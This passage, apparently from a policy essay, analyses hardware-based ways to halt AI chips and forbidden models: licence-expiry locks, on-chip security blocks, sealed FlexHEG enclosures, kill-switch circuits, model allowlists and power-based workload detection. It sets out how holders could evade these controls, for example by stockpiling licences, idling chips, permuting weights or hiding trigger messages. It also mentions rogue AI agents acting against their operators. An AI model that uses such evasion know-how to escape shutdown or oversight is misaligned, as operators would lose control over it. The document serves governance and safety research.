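Licences are harder to enforce on chips already sold, because their present firmware keeps working until the owner replaces it. Petrie suggests that a government could order owners to install the update, the Commerce Department could make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, or the manufacturer could withdraw the warranty from chips without it. Owners who complied could prove it with an attestation that the chip had the new firmware and would no longer accept the old one.

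These measures would probably work on large cloud companies, which are easy to find and want to buy the next generation of chips, but not on smugglers, who have no warranty to lose and buy through intermediaries. A foreign government could forbid the update. So the holders most likely to refuse it are the ones the authoriser would most want to be able to stop.

The update would still be useful because chips change hands. If a company in Singapore installs it this year and someone steals the chips next year, they will stop working within one licence period, and rollback protection prevents the thief from restoring the old firmware. O'Gara and colleagues consider mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips especially valuable, because new designs take years and manufacturers keep selling chips without locks in the meantime.

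### From the decision to the halt

Refusing a licence has no effect until the current one runs out. Suppose that every licence lasts for a time L, that chips run constantly, and that they renew at different times, each at the moment its old licence expires. When the authoriser decides to stop renewing, some chips have just received a licence and others are about to need one. The remaining time is spread evenly between zero and L, so:

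average delay = L / 2

longest delay = L

With one-day licences, the average chip stops after 12 hours and the last one after 24. With thirty-day licences, the average chip stops after 15 days and the last one after 30. The criminal group with 500 accelerators would lose about 21 chips an hour under one-day licences. Under thirty-day licences, it would lose about 17 a day and still have about 380 after a week.

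Much of the work on licensing is about training, where this kind of delay matters less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), for example, includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt large training runs. A thirty-day licence that is not renewed would stop a three-month run partway, leaving an unfinished model. An open-weight model is already trained and can do harm from the first hour. Even a one-day licence would be too slow to interrupt a cyberattack that takes an afternoon, though it could stop the attackers from repeating the attack every day for a month.

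The owner of the chips can lengthen the delay. Under Petrie's 2024 design, an owner could stockpile licences, and each spare one would add another L. Petrie proposes that the authoriser issue more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. An owner could also leave some chips switched on but idle, since each licence allows a set amount of work and an idle chip uses little of it. Those chips could start computing after the authoriser had cut the owner off. They would get no more work out of their licences than other chips, but the owner could choose when they did it.

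### Short licences and network failures

Shorter licences let a refusal stop chips sooner, but they also make accidental shutdowns more likely, because a broken connection blocks a new licence just as a refusal does. If the licensing service fails for 12 hours, half of all chips on one-day licences stop, including those in hospitals and banks, compared with fewer than 2% of chips on thirty-day licences.

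Even 2% could be disruptive. A large computing job may run on a thousand chips, and it can stall if one of them drops out. If the chips have thirty-day licences staggered evenly, one licence expires about every 43 minutes. Operators would need to keep spare chips or renew all the licences together.

Petrie's 2025 paper therefore suggests that licences last for days, to leave time to restore the connection. It also recommends emergency channels, such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device. Another option is to keep the licences short but let owners renew early. If each renewal adds L days and owners always renew when they have m days left, an outage shorter than m days doesn't interrupt anyone's use. However, this reserve also delays every deliberate halt by another m days, so the average delay becomes m + L / 2 and the longest becomes m + L.

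| Licence length | Reserve at renewal | Average delay | Longest delay | Chips stopped by a 12-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | none | 12 hours | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 2.5 days | 3 days | none |
| 7 days | none | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7% |
| 30 days | none | 15 days | 30 days | 1.7% |

One-day licences with a two-day reserve look like the best of these. They keep chips running through a weekend's outage but stop every chip within three days, which is sooner than the average chip stops on a seven-day licence. However, every chip needs a new licence each day, so 100,000 chips would need 36.5 million licences a year, compared with about 1.2 million for thirty-day licences. Software could handle most of this, but where chips have no network connection, someone would have to carry the messages in and out each day. An authoriser could give such sites longer licences, but a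 hidden model would also be easiest to run there.

The outage might also be deliberate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use a remote means of disabling chips to attack the infrastructure that depends on them. They consider such mechanisms justified, if at all, only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Attackers could trigger a dead-man's switch without forging a command or stealing a key, simply by keeping the licensing service offline for longer than the reserve. Without a reserve, the first chips would stop within minutes of the attack, while a two-day reserve would give the authoriser time to repair the service or send out licences by another route.

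## Off-switch circuits built into new chips

In 2025, Petrie proposed a lock for future chips that would check the licence in thousands of places, rather than in one as a firmware lock does. Each check would be made by a small circuit called a security block, which would also control a piece of logic that the chip needs for its ordinary work. An owner who bypassed one block would still have to bypass thousands of others.

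### Inside a security block

Each block goes through the licence cycle with its own source of random numbers for nonces, circuit for checking signatures and counter for the remaining allowance. The random numbers come from tiny timing irregularities in a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose signal flips back and forth. The factory wires the authoriser's public key into the circuit so that nobody can replace it later, and the block holds no secret for a thief to read.

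When a block's allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks could perform part of an addition. Once such blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong or never arrive.

A small controller on the chip would collect the nonces from all the blocks, send them off the chip and distribute the licences that came back. The controller needs little protection because somebody who took it over couldn't forge licences and could only withhold them, which would stop the chip.

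### Size, nonces and traffic

The signature check takes up nearly all of a block. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up very little of it:

40,000 × 10,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit for a security block. Smartcards and payment terminals use a good deal of space to detect interference and hide their secrets from measuring instruments, and a security block would need similar defences. The objection is only partly right. Petrie's main block would need to detect interference, but it has no secret to hide. If each block grew to five times the size, 10,000 of them would take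 up 2.5% of the chip, or the designer could fit 2,000 into the original 0.5%. That would make the lock more expensive, but not impractical.

The nonces are 128 bits long, allowing about 3.4 × 10^38 values, so that a block is very unlikely to repeat one and accept an old licence. Petrie assumes 36 × 10^12 earlier licences and puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of them at about 10^-25. In a footnote, he derives that total from a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use, but those figures multiply to 3.65 × 10^12. The larger total is consistent with 10,000 blocks per chip.

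Even if ten billion blocks each generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be below one in a million. A faulty generator, whose numbers are less random than they look, is a more realistic danger. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block so that one bad source does little harm.

The blocks would also produce a lot of messages. Each nonce takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at every renewal. Petrie's estimate of roughly 10 kilobytes fits about 1,000 blocks. This traffic would be negligible on an ordinary network, but Petrie expects concern at data centres that stay offline for security. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a guard checking an outgoing memory stick couldn't tell whether it held nonces or stolen files. With daily licences, the authoriser would have to produce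 a billion signatures a day for 100,000 chips, or about 11,600 a second, compared with 100,000 a day if each chip needed only one.

### What the allowance means for a lightly used chip

Each operation takes one unit off a block's allowance, so a lightly used chip takes longer to run out. Suppose that a licence allows as much work as a chip can do in a time L, and that the chip is busy for a fraction u of the time. Then:

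time until the chip stops = L / u

A chip with a one-day licence stops after a day if it runs constantly, after 20 days if it is in use 5% of the time, and after 100 days if it is in use 1% of the time. Refusing to renew a licence therefore limits how much more computing the holder can do, but it doesn't set a date by which the chip must stop. A criminal group with 500 newly licensed accelerators could use up its allowance in a day, or run them 5% of the time for nearly three weeks and get as much computing done each day as 25 accelerators running constantly. That is a small fraction of the group's previous capacity, but an AI agent that computes only occasionally could stay active long after the authoriser had decided to stop it.

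The group would have to keep the power on throughout, because every block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. This rule would also burden honest owners. A university that switches its machines off at night would need new licences for every block each morning. After a power cut, none of a data centre's chips could work until the authoriser issued new licences. Renewing licences two days early would protect the data centre from a network failure, but a power cut would erase that reserve. If a storm cut both electricity and internet access, the chips could remain unusable until somebody delivered the licences in person.

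Each block also counts only its own operations, so the blocks wouldn't all use up their allowances at the same time. If a program used one part of the chip twice as heavily as the rest, the blocks there would stop first, and the chip would start to fail while the other blocks still had half their allowances left. The authoriser would have to set allowances based on the busiest blocks, so programs that spread their work evenly would get somewhat more computing per licence.

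### Do thousands of blocks make a stronger lock?

Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that security blocks reverse this. Suppose that an attacker could disable any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of doing it 10,000 times in a row would be:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

That is about one in 22,000. Petrie proposes putting the lock's transistors right beside the logic they control, which would make each attempt even riskier because a mistake would ruin the chip.

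This calculation assumes that the attacker needs to disable every block. Petrie says so in one place but says in another that disabling a majority would be enough, which would be much easier. The number needed depends on how much of the chip an owner can do without. Chips can work without all of their parts, and manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty sections switched off. Petrie therefore wants auditors to check the layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks.

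The calculation also assumes that each block is a separate obstacle. If all 10,000 are copies of one design, a mistake in the signature check is in all of them, and someone who finds a way to exploit it may not need to touch the circuits at all. A thief with the authoriser's private key could likewise license every block. Petrie's remedy for design flaws is to mix several kinds of block on one chip:

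- **Blocks without random numbers.** These would make nonces from the block's identity number and a permanent count of the licences it has used, which takes one fuse per licence, as in the firmware design.
- **Blocks with a shared secret key.** These would use a different type of cryptography, in case quantum computers eventually break the signatures. But they would have a secret that someone could try to extract, so each block would need its own key.
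- **Blocks without cryptography.** The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in each block and give the authoriser a copy. Every licence would have to quote 50 of them, chosen at random by the block.

An eavesdropper could gradually learn the secret in the blocks without cryptography. After 100 licences, the eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new request. Trying all 2^25 possibilities, or about 34 million, would take just over a year at one guess per second. One hundred licences would last five years with monthly renewals and some restarts, but little more than three months if the chip restarted every day.

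Using thousands of blocks also gives the lock more ways to fail an honest owner. If one faulty block could spoil a chip's results, and each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, one chip in 1,000 would fail because of its lock. Petrie replies that chipmakers already test many other components in the same way. This is a good answer for ordinary manufacturing faults, since the blocks add only 0.5% to the circuitry that can go wrong. It's weaker for a design error, which could stop every chip of that model and which a software update couldn't fix.

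### A guard inside a sealed box

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a single, strongly protected lock instead of many small ones. In this design, known as FlexHEG, each accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure with a much smaller "guarantee processor". All data going to or from the accelerator pass through this processor, which can block them or limit the accelerator's power if the licence has expired.

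The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from removing the guard. A mesh of fine conductors runs through its walls, and sensors continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, on battery power if necessary. If someone drills or cuts through the mesh, the readings change and the device wipes its secret keys. It can also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many tiny fuses in it.

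An expired licence stops a chip until a new licence arrives, but a breach of the enclosure may destroy it. In the later version described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), permanent disablement is optional, and the circuits that respond to tampering are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Whoever controlled the licences could therefore pause a foreign buyer's chips but could not destroy them by remote command.

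The battery can also keep a clock running while the main power is off, so a licence could expire at a set time, however little the owner had used the chip. If a device counted cycles instead, operators could save up their allowance. Petrie and colleagues suggest catching this by requiring reports of how much each chip has been used, but a protected clock would be simpler.

Companies have put sealed enclosures around cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140-3, the American standard for such equipment. AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of solid copper would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. That is tolerable, but a chip of the same size drawing twice the power would be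 about 85°C hotter. They also consider liquid cooling inside the enclosure, with a heat exchanger at the wall.

False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 wrongly detected a break-in each year, an operator with 100,000 individually enclosed accelerators would have 100 chips a year wipe their keys and perhaps destroy themselves. Putting several chips in one enclosure would save on enclosures, but accelerators fail often, and a technician replacing one would have to open the enclosure without setting off the alarm.

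Ansari finds FlexHEG the easier of the two designs to protect physically, because the designer can concentrate on one hardened boundary. But the guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and it may slow the accelerator, since everything passes through it. The 2024 report estimates that encrypting all traffic between chips would take roughly 3% of an H100's computing power. If the guarantee processor is on a separate chip, someone could also divert accelerators from the factory before the two are assembled, unless each accelerator is designed not to work without its own guarantee processor.

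FlexHEG could probably arrive sooner than security blocks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests replacing the component that connects an accelerator to the network with one that contains a guarantee processor. Other companies might be able to do this without the chipmaker's help. But an owner can separate an added part from the accelerator more easily than a circuit inside it, so the enclosure has to be good enough to prevent this.

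### A switch triggered from outside

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a circuit that stops a chip on command, without waiting for a licence to run out. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message. The circuit scans data on its way to the chip's memory for this message, verifies the message with a stored secret key, and then disables or slows the chip. A counter prevents anyone from reusing a recorded message. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model, and no software can switch it off.

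Forzani wrote the circuit in the kind of code that manufacturers use to make chips, and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, that are much simpler than a commercial accelerator. Tests on the code confirmed that the circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched as intended. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at the speed of a typical data-centre GPU.

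The message still has to reach the chip. Forzani tried hiding its bytes in ordinary-looking English sentences, encoding them in the numbers a language model uses to represent the sentences' meaning. But the sentences were unusual enough for statistical analysis to pick them out, and the decoding program used the chip in a recognisably different way from normal inference. Even a perfectly disguised message wouldn't reach a chip on an isolated machine, which is the case dead-man's switches are meant for.

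A thief who extracted the key from a chip in Forzani's design could send false shutdown commands to every chip that shared it, whereas a thief who stole the authoriser's key for security blocks in Petrie's design could keep chips running without permission. Each chip in Forzani's design would therefore need its own key, and the monitor would need a list of them all.

The thesis treats the AI model as the adversary, and OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has made a similar argument. AI safety "has to be built into the hardware," he said at an industry conference, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He pointed out that safety software assumes the operator can always pull the plug, and he wanted to be certain that the operator could. OpenAI's proposals included equipment to detect abnormal behaviour and kill switches built into clusters of AI chips. Nvidia's Sentry,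 launched in September 2026, has the related aim of monitoring AI agents and quarantining those that go outside their boundaries, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

These switches are for the operator's own use, like the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants that *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives as precedents. A refinery's operators want the shutdown system to work and pay people to maintain it, whereas someone running a forbidden model wants the switch to fail. Ho's remarks are therefore good evidence that a major customer wants off switches in hardware, but not that OpenAI would accept one that somebody else controlled, or that such a switch would still work if the chip's owner tried to disable it.

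### Who could defeat the lock?

Petrie's main concern is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The lock should prevent such a group from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. For 10,000 chips, the budget comes to $100,000 each, more than an H100 costs. The group might therefore be able to afford even an expensive attack, so the lock has to be strong enough that the group would do better to get its computing elsewhere. A group that wanted to run only a few copies of an open-weight model could spend far more on each chip, but Petrie's target doesn't cover such a group.

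Ansari divides adversaries into three levels. Companies trying to save money or avoid paperwork would mostly look for mistakes in firmware and licensing rules. Existing protections can deal with many of these if manufacturers apply them properly. Well-funded criminal groups could attack some chips physically, but probably not on an industrial scale. States have specialised laboratories and could get into individual chips, but repeating the work on thousands would be implausibly expensive even for them.

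A state could do more damage by corrupting the design or the factory, since every chip would then have the same weakness. Petrie proposes auditing the finished design and then examining a random sample of chips in detail. If a factory had altered one chip in 100, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspectors would still have to recognise the change, however. O'Gara and colleagues warn that as chips grow more complex, hidden alterations become harder to find, although the chips also become harder to attack.

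Ansari concludes that a breakable lock is acceptable if it costs companies and criminals more to defeat than to obey, and if it leaves evidence when a state tampers with its own chips. This standard is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect violations but cannot switch a reactor off. It is sensible for a treaty, because a government that expects to get caught may decide not to cheat. But it is too weak for shutting down an AI model, because a state that doesn't mind getting caught can break the seals and keep running it. Petrie and Aarne accept this, and say that against open defiance the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker gets through.

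Research on existing protected hardware is not very reassuring. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, and continue to find them in a comparable system for Arm-based chips. Makers of confidential-computing systems generally don't promise to prevent sophisticated physical attacks. RAND researchers, whose work Ansari cites, noted that the H100's security features are meant to protect cloud customers who share a machine and don't defend the GPU's own operation against physical attack.

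A purpose-built lock might still work, since most of these products have a different job. O'Gara and colleagues point out that designers have usually tried to protect a device's user, but the user of an AI chip may be the attacker. Much of the research on physical tampering concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, and few people have tested the same defences on AI accelerators. The equipment for examining and altering chips is also getting cheaper. The best sealed enclosures have a strong public record, but Petrie and colleagues could not tell whether a state could break into them or how much that would cost per device.

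O'Gara and colleagues think the short working life of accelerators, which they put at around three years, offers some protection. Each new generation can fix the last one's flaws and force attackers to start again. That helps if the danger comes from the newest and largest models, which need the newest chips, but less if it comes from an open-weight model that already runs well on older chips, because an attacker who has unlocked those has no need to upgrade.

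### Has anyone built one?

In April 2026 Ansari rated each of the 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". FlexHEG and off-switches built into chips, including Petrie's security blocks, were rated "requires R&D", which means that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Disabling chips remotely got the same rating on technical grounds, but Ansari considered it politically speculative because many countries would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers.

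Forzani finished his thesis six days after the date on Ansari's review. His circuit exists as tested code, but nobody has made it into a chip or put it in a commercial accelerator. The FlexHEG researchers announced in 2024 that they were building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, without all the security their full design requires. Petrie and Aarne later referred to a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. Such a device could help show what a chip has been doing, but it doesn't stop the chip.

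The working hardware closest to a built-in off switch has a different purpose. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that starts a job on an accelerator only if a separate circuit board has approved it. The gate runs on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The board encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number, and the gate checks the whole job before any part of it reaches the accelerator. In tests with a small device running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated.

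The check adds about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass through the model's weights, which takes 210 jobs. If the board stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would soon run out of work, which is much quicker than waiting for a daily licence to expire. This is encouraging for the first premise, that a chip can be made to stop without its holder's consent, but has no bearing on the second. El-Hadedy designed the gate to protect a device from faulty or hostile software. The design does not cover physical attacks and assumes that someone trustworthy controls the FPGA's configuration. A criminal group that had the device would control the configuration.

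There is no publicly known prototype of a kill switch that works inside a modern AI accelerator and resists tampering by its owner. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips, if chipmakers won't cooperate. Researchers could use one to test whether a few hundred security blocks renew their licences reliably and recover properly from a power cut. They could learn much less about tampering, because that depends on the size and exact position of the circuits, and an FPGA arranges them differently from a finished accelerator. To test tamper resistance, they would need a manufacturer to make real chips containing the blocks and let independent experts try to break them.

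## Stopping one model or stopping every chip

Even a perfect lock would stop every program on a chip, because the licence schemes described so far don't distinguish between models. If a criminal group's open-weight model and a hospital's scan-reading software shared an accelerator, an expired licence would stop both. The authoriser needs a way to stop only the criminal group's model, or a good reason to accept the damage from stopping everything.

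Software on the host computer breaks a model's work into small jobs, such as multiplying one table of numbers by another, and sends them to the chip along with the weights. Nothing in these jobs identifies the model, and a weather simulation may consist of similar ones. Operators also split large models among several chips, so each chip may hold only a fraction of the weights. Any means of recognising a model therefore has to be added, and the operator controls the software that sends jobs to the chip.

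### A list of forbidden models

An authoriser could list forbidden models and require chips to refuse to run them. A chip could recognise a model by computing a hash of the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula produces from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files practically never share one.

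Even the smallest change to a file gives it an unrelated hash. The SHA-256 hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins ef537f25. Changing one weight in a model from 0.0132 to 0.0133 also gives an unrelated hash, although the model's answers would be practically the same.

Suppose that a forbidden model has 70 billion weights. By nudging one weight, the holder can make 70 billion different files, each with its own hash. Nudging two gives:

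70 billion × 70 billion / 2 ≈ 2.45 × 10^21

No list of hashes could include every version of a model. Quantisation and fine-tuning both change the weights, so many people's copies would stop matching the list without their intending it. Saving the same weights in another file format can also change the hash.

A looser fingerprint could flag any model whose weights are close to those of a forbidden one. It would catch many fine-tuned copies, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But a holder can disguise the weights without changing what the model does, for example by reordering the units inside a layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match. A detector could try to undo this, but the holder could then add other disguises.

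A loose match can also stop models it shouldn't. Suppose the criminal group fine-tuned a popular open-weight model to write malware, while a hospital fine-tuned the same model to summarise patients' notes. A fingerprint loose enough to match the group's next version might also match the hospital's. Stopping both would be justified if the original model were dangerous, but not if the danger came only from the group's changes.

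A cloud company could still easily use a list of forbidden hashes to catch customers who run a forbidden model file unchanged, but the list would not stop anyone willing to spend a few minutes altering the file.

### A list of permitted models

The authoriser could instead list the models that chips may run and have the chips refuse everything else. If a holder then changed even one weight in a listed model, the copy's hash would no longer match the list and the chips would refuse to run it.

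The chip would need a reliable way to establish which model it was running. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a September survey of 20 mechanisms for governing inference, rates three methods that could help:

- **Attestation from a protected enclave.** An isolated part of the machine signs a statement about the code and model it is running. Ansari rates this "near-term", or roughly two to three years away. Nvidia and some cloud companies already sell the underlying technology, but the major AI services don't offer it with their models' answers.
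- **A certificate for each output.** This would tie an answer to the question, the weights and the enclave that produced it. Ansari rates it "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away.
- **A zero-knowledge proof.** This is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, which reveals nothing about the weights. It also "requires R&D", because producing such proofs for the largest models takes far too much computing to be commercially practical.

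These methods would let a distant party learn which model had run, but a lock would still have to act on that information. The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design could be a good place for the check, since all data going to the accelerator pass through it. It would have to keep checking, or the holder could load a permitted model, pass the check and then replace the weights.

Ansari gives a good reason to prefer this approach to safeguards inside the model. Someone can fine-tune a model to get round a filter, but the altered weights will still fail an honestly run identity check. The licences for individual models that Petrie has suggested would depend on the same kind of check.

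The drawback is that every new model needs approval, and much AI research consists of making new models. Training changes the weights at every step, so a run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 sets of weights that nobody could have listed in advance. The authoriser would therefore have to license training as an activity. But each training step begins by running the model on some examples, which involves much the same computing as inference. Someone with a training licence could load a forbidden model, keep its answers and discard the changes to its weights.

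A hospital that fine-tunes a model privately could submit a hash of the model without revealing its weights. But a hash doesn't show what a model can do, so the authoriser would have to test the model itself. Testing might expose information about the hospital's patients, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

Automatically approving small changes to a permitted model would spare the hospital this trouble, but it would also let through the kind of change the authoriser most needs to examine. A small change can be enough to make a model dangerous, as when fine-tuning removes its safety training.

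Reviewing everything would take a large staff. If people submitted a million new versions a year and each took one hour to review, the authoriser would need about 556 reviewers working 1,800 hours a year. An hour is also very little time to look for dangerous abilities. The list would have to cover simulations and other programs too, or a holder could disguise a forbidden model as one of them. Open-source advocates also object to having to ask permission at all.

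A list of permitted models would suit a company that runs a few fixed models for millions of customers much better than a university that makes new ones every day. An authoriser could apply the list only to large clusters and exempt small research machines. This would limit how widely anyone could use a forbidden model, but copies could still run on the exempt machines.

### Recognising a model by its power and traffic

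Data-centre operators can learn something about a job without seeing the weights, by measuring how much electricity it uses and how much data it moves. In an earlier review of hardware mechanisms, Ansari cites work by Heim and colleagues in which classifiers identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the accelerator's cores were, and were trained on datasets such as records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster.

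Monitoring power use is useful for finding training runs in data centres whose operators cooperate, but it is of little use for detecting inference. A large training run uses a great deal of power for days or weeks. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to 150 kilowatts around the clock. Power use for inference rises and falls with users' requests, and a single server may be enough. Power use alone also doesn't distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring gives false alarms.

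Stopping an open-weight model also requires telling one inference job from another. Fine-tuning normally changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement. The group's malware-writing model and the hospital's note-summarising model would therefore do almost the same calculations and use nearly the same amount of power. Measurements might identify a model's family but would not reliably identify which version was running.

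Even if a classifier could recognise a forbidden model 95% of the time, and clear a harmless job equally often, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs run the forbidden model:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

Only about one alarm in 54 would be right. An investigator could treat each alarm as a reason to look further, but a lock that stopped chips automatically would shut down 4,995 legitimate jobs along with the 95 it was meant to stop.

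The accuracy would probably fall if the holder tried to hide the work by adding pointless calculations, slowing the chip down or mixing several jobs together. Ansari says that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against such disguises, and that they already do worse when training is spread across several providers. Some networks also split a single inference request among computers in different places.

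In the newer survey, Ansari rates power monitoring of inference "speculative" because no major provider offers it and there is little research on it. Ansari gives a "near-term" rating to classifying workloads by logging "experts", which only works for models that send each piece of text through a few of their many parts, called experts. The pattern of experts used can show, for example, whether a model is writing code or recalling facts. But the software running the model produces these records, so a holder could withhold them or make them up.

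Measurements inside the chip would be harder to avoid. Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for finding software faults. Even a better-protected counter would show how many multiplications the chip had done but not which model they were for.

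### Licences for named customers and sites

An authoriser could avoid the recognition problem by targeting chip holders instead of models. Each licence would name a customer or site, and the authoriser would stop renewing the licences of anyone running the forbidden model. This needs no new chip feature. Against a group with 500 diverted accelerators, it would work almost as well as recognising the model, because only that group would lose the use of its chips.

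Refusing licences works less well where chip users share a data centre. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 chips in a rented data centre run the model. If the authoriser can refuse a licence only to the whole site, stopping those 200 chips would also stop the other 9,800. The cloud company could instead close the customer's account, which doesn't require a lock in the chip.

Cloud companies would need to know their customers well enough to do this. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up the chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning when the total neared a set threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several providers, unless the providers compared records. A threshold low enough to catch a few copies of a model would also catch many ordinary customers.

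The authoriser must also find out who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need in shaping international responses. If the agents were running on servers they had broken into, the licence holders would be victims. Refusing to renew a hospital's licences would stop both the agents and the hospital's own work on those machines.

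### The gap on the user's own hardware

In the September survey, Ansari rates 15 of 20 mechanisms "currently deployable", meaning a major provider already uses the underlying technology. But the evidence comes from the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where the provider runs the model and can see each request.

Ansari gives no separate ratings for models on the user's own hardware. The survey treats them as a gap in coverage, with "no shared monitoring substrate at all". In other words, no company stands between the user and the model to keep records or cut the user off. The closest the survey comes to a determined holder with its own machines is its assessment of a state that runs its own servers:

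| Mechanism | Readiness at commercial providers | Protection against a state running its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Logging which experts a model uses | Near-term | Inadequate |
| Monitoring the power used by inference | Speculative | Inadequate |
| Attestation from a protected enclave | Near-term | Partial |
| A certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| A zero-knowledge proof | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
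| Licensing and access control | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Suspension or shutdown by the provider | Currently deployable | Inadequate |

Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and the other three partial. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody independently checked them. A second engineer did check the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms and agreed on five. Still, it is hard to dispute the main reason for the low ratings, which is that most of the mechanisms work only if the party running the model cooperates.

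The last row of the table could easily mislead a policymaker, because shutdown is "currently deployable" only for models that a provider hosts. For copies on private machines, Ansari relies on controls in the accelerators themselves. Those controls might reach such copies, but a built-in off switch still has no working prototype.

### What a blanket halt would stop

If the authoriser can't identify the model or its holder, it can refuse to renew any licence. Chatbots, coding assistants, machine translation and speech recognition would then stop wherever they ran on licensed accelerators. Software that reads medical scans or detects fraud would stop too, as would much scientific computing. Much ordinary software, such as email and payroll, runs on other processors and would keep working, except where it relied on an AI service.

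A blanket halt would leave the weights on the holder's disk, and the model could start again as soon as the chips did. The halt would therefore have to last until another remedy was in place, such as repairing the systems under attack or finding the people responsible.

With one-day licences and a two-day reserve, chips in constant use would stop two to three days after the authoriser decided to stop renewals. If the authoriser found that the alarm was false and resumed renewals within two days, none of these chips would stop. If it resumed renewals after seven days, the average chip would have been idle for 4.5 days. The forbidden model would have run freely for the first 2.5 days and then been stopped for the same 4.5 days.

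If a million accelerators each rented for $2 an hour, halting them would cost their owners $48 million a day. The loss would pass $100 million, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold for economic damage, in just over two days. Customers would probably lose more than the owners, because they rent chips for work they expect to be worth more than the rent.

Restoring licences in stages would reduce the harm. The authoriser could start with hospitals and emergency services, then restore licences to companies that let inspectors see what their chips were running. But if 1,000 data centres needed a visit and inspectors managed 20 a day, the last would wait 50 days. The authoriser could exempt hospitals from the start, but their chips would then be the best place to hide the model.

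The authoriser would also have to decide when the danger justified a blanket halt. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It adds that open models are harder to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight. An authoriser might therefore learn of the danger late and have to act on weak evidence, even though a blanket halt would certainly cause damage.

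### Three other global measures

A blanket halt seems less extreme when compared with the other options for a worst case. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human life on a large scale. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. It also doesn't assess chip locks, since it suggests other hardware-based options as a subject for future work.

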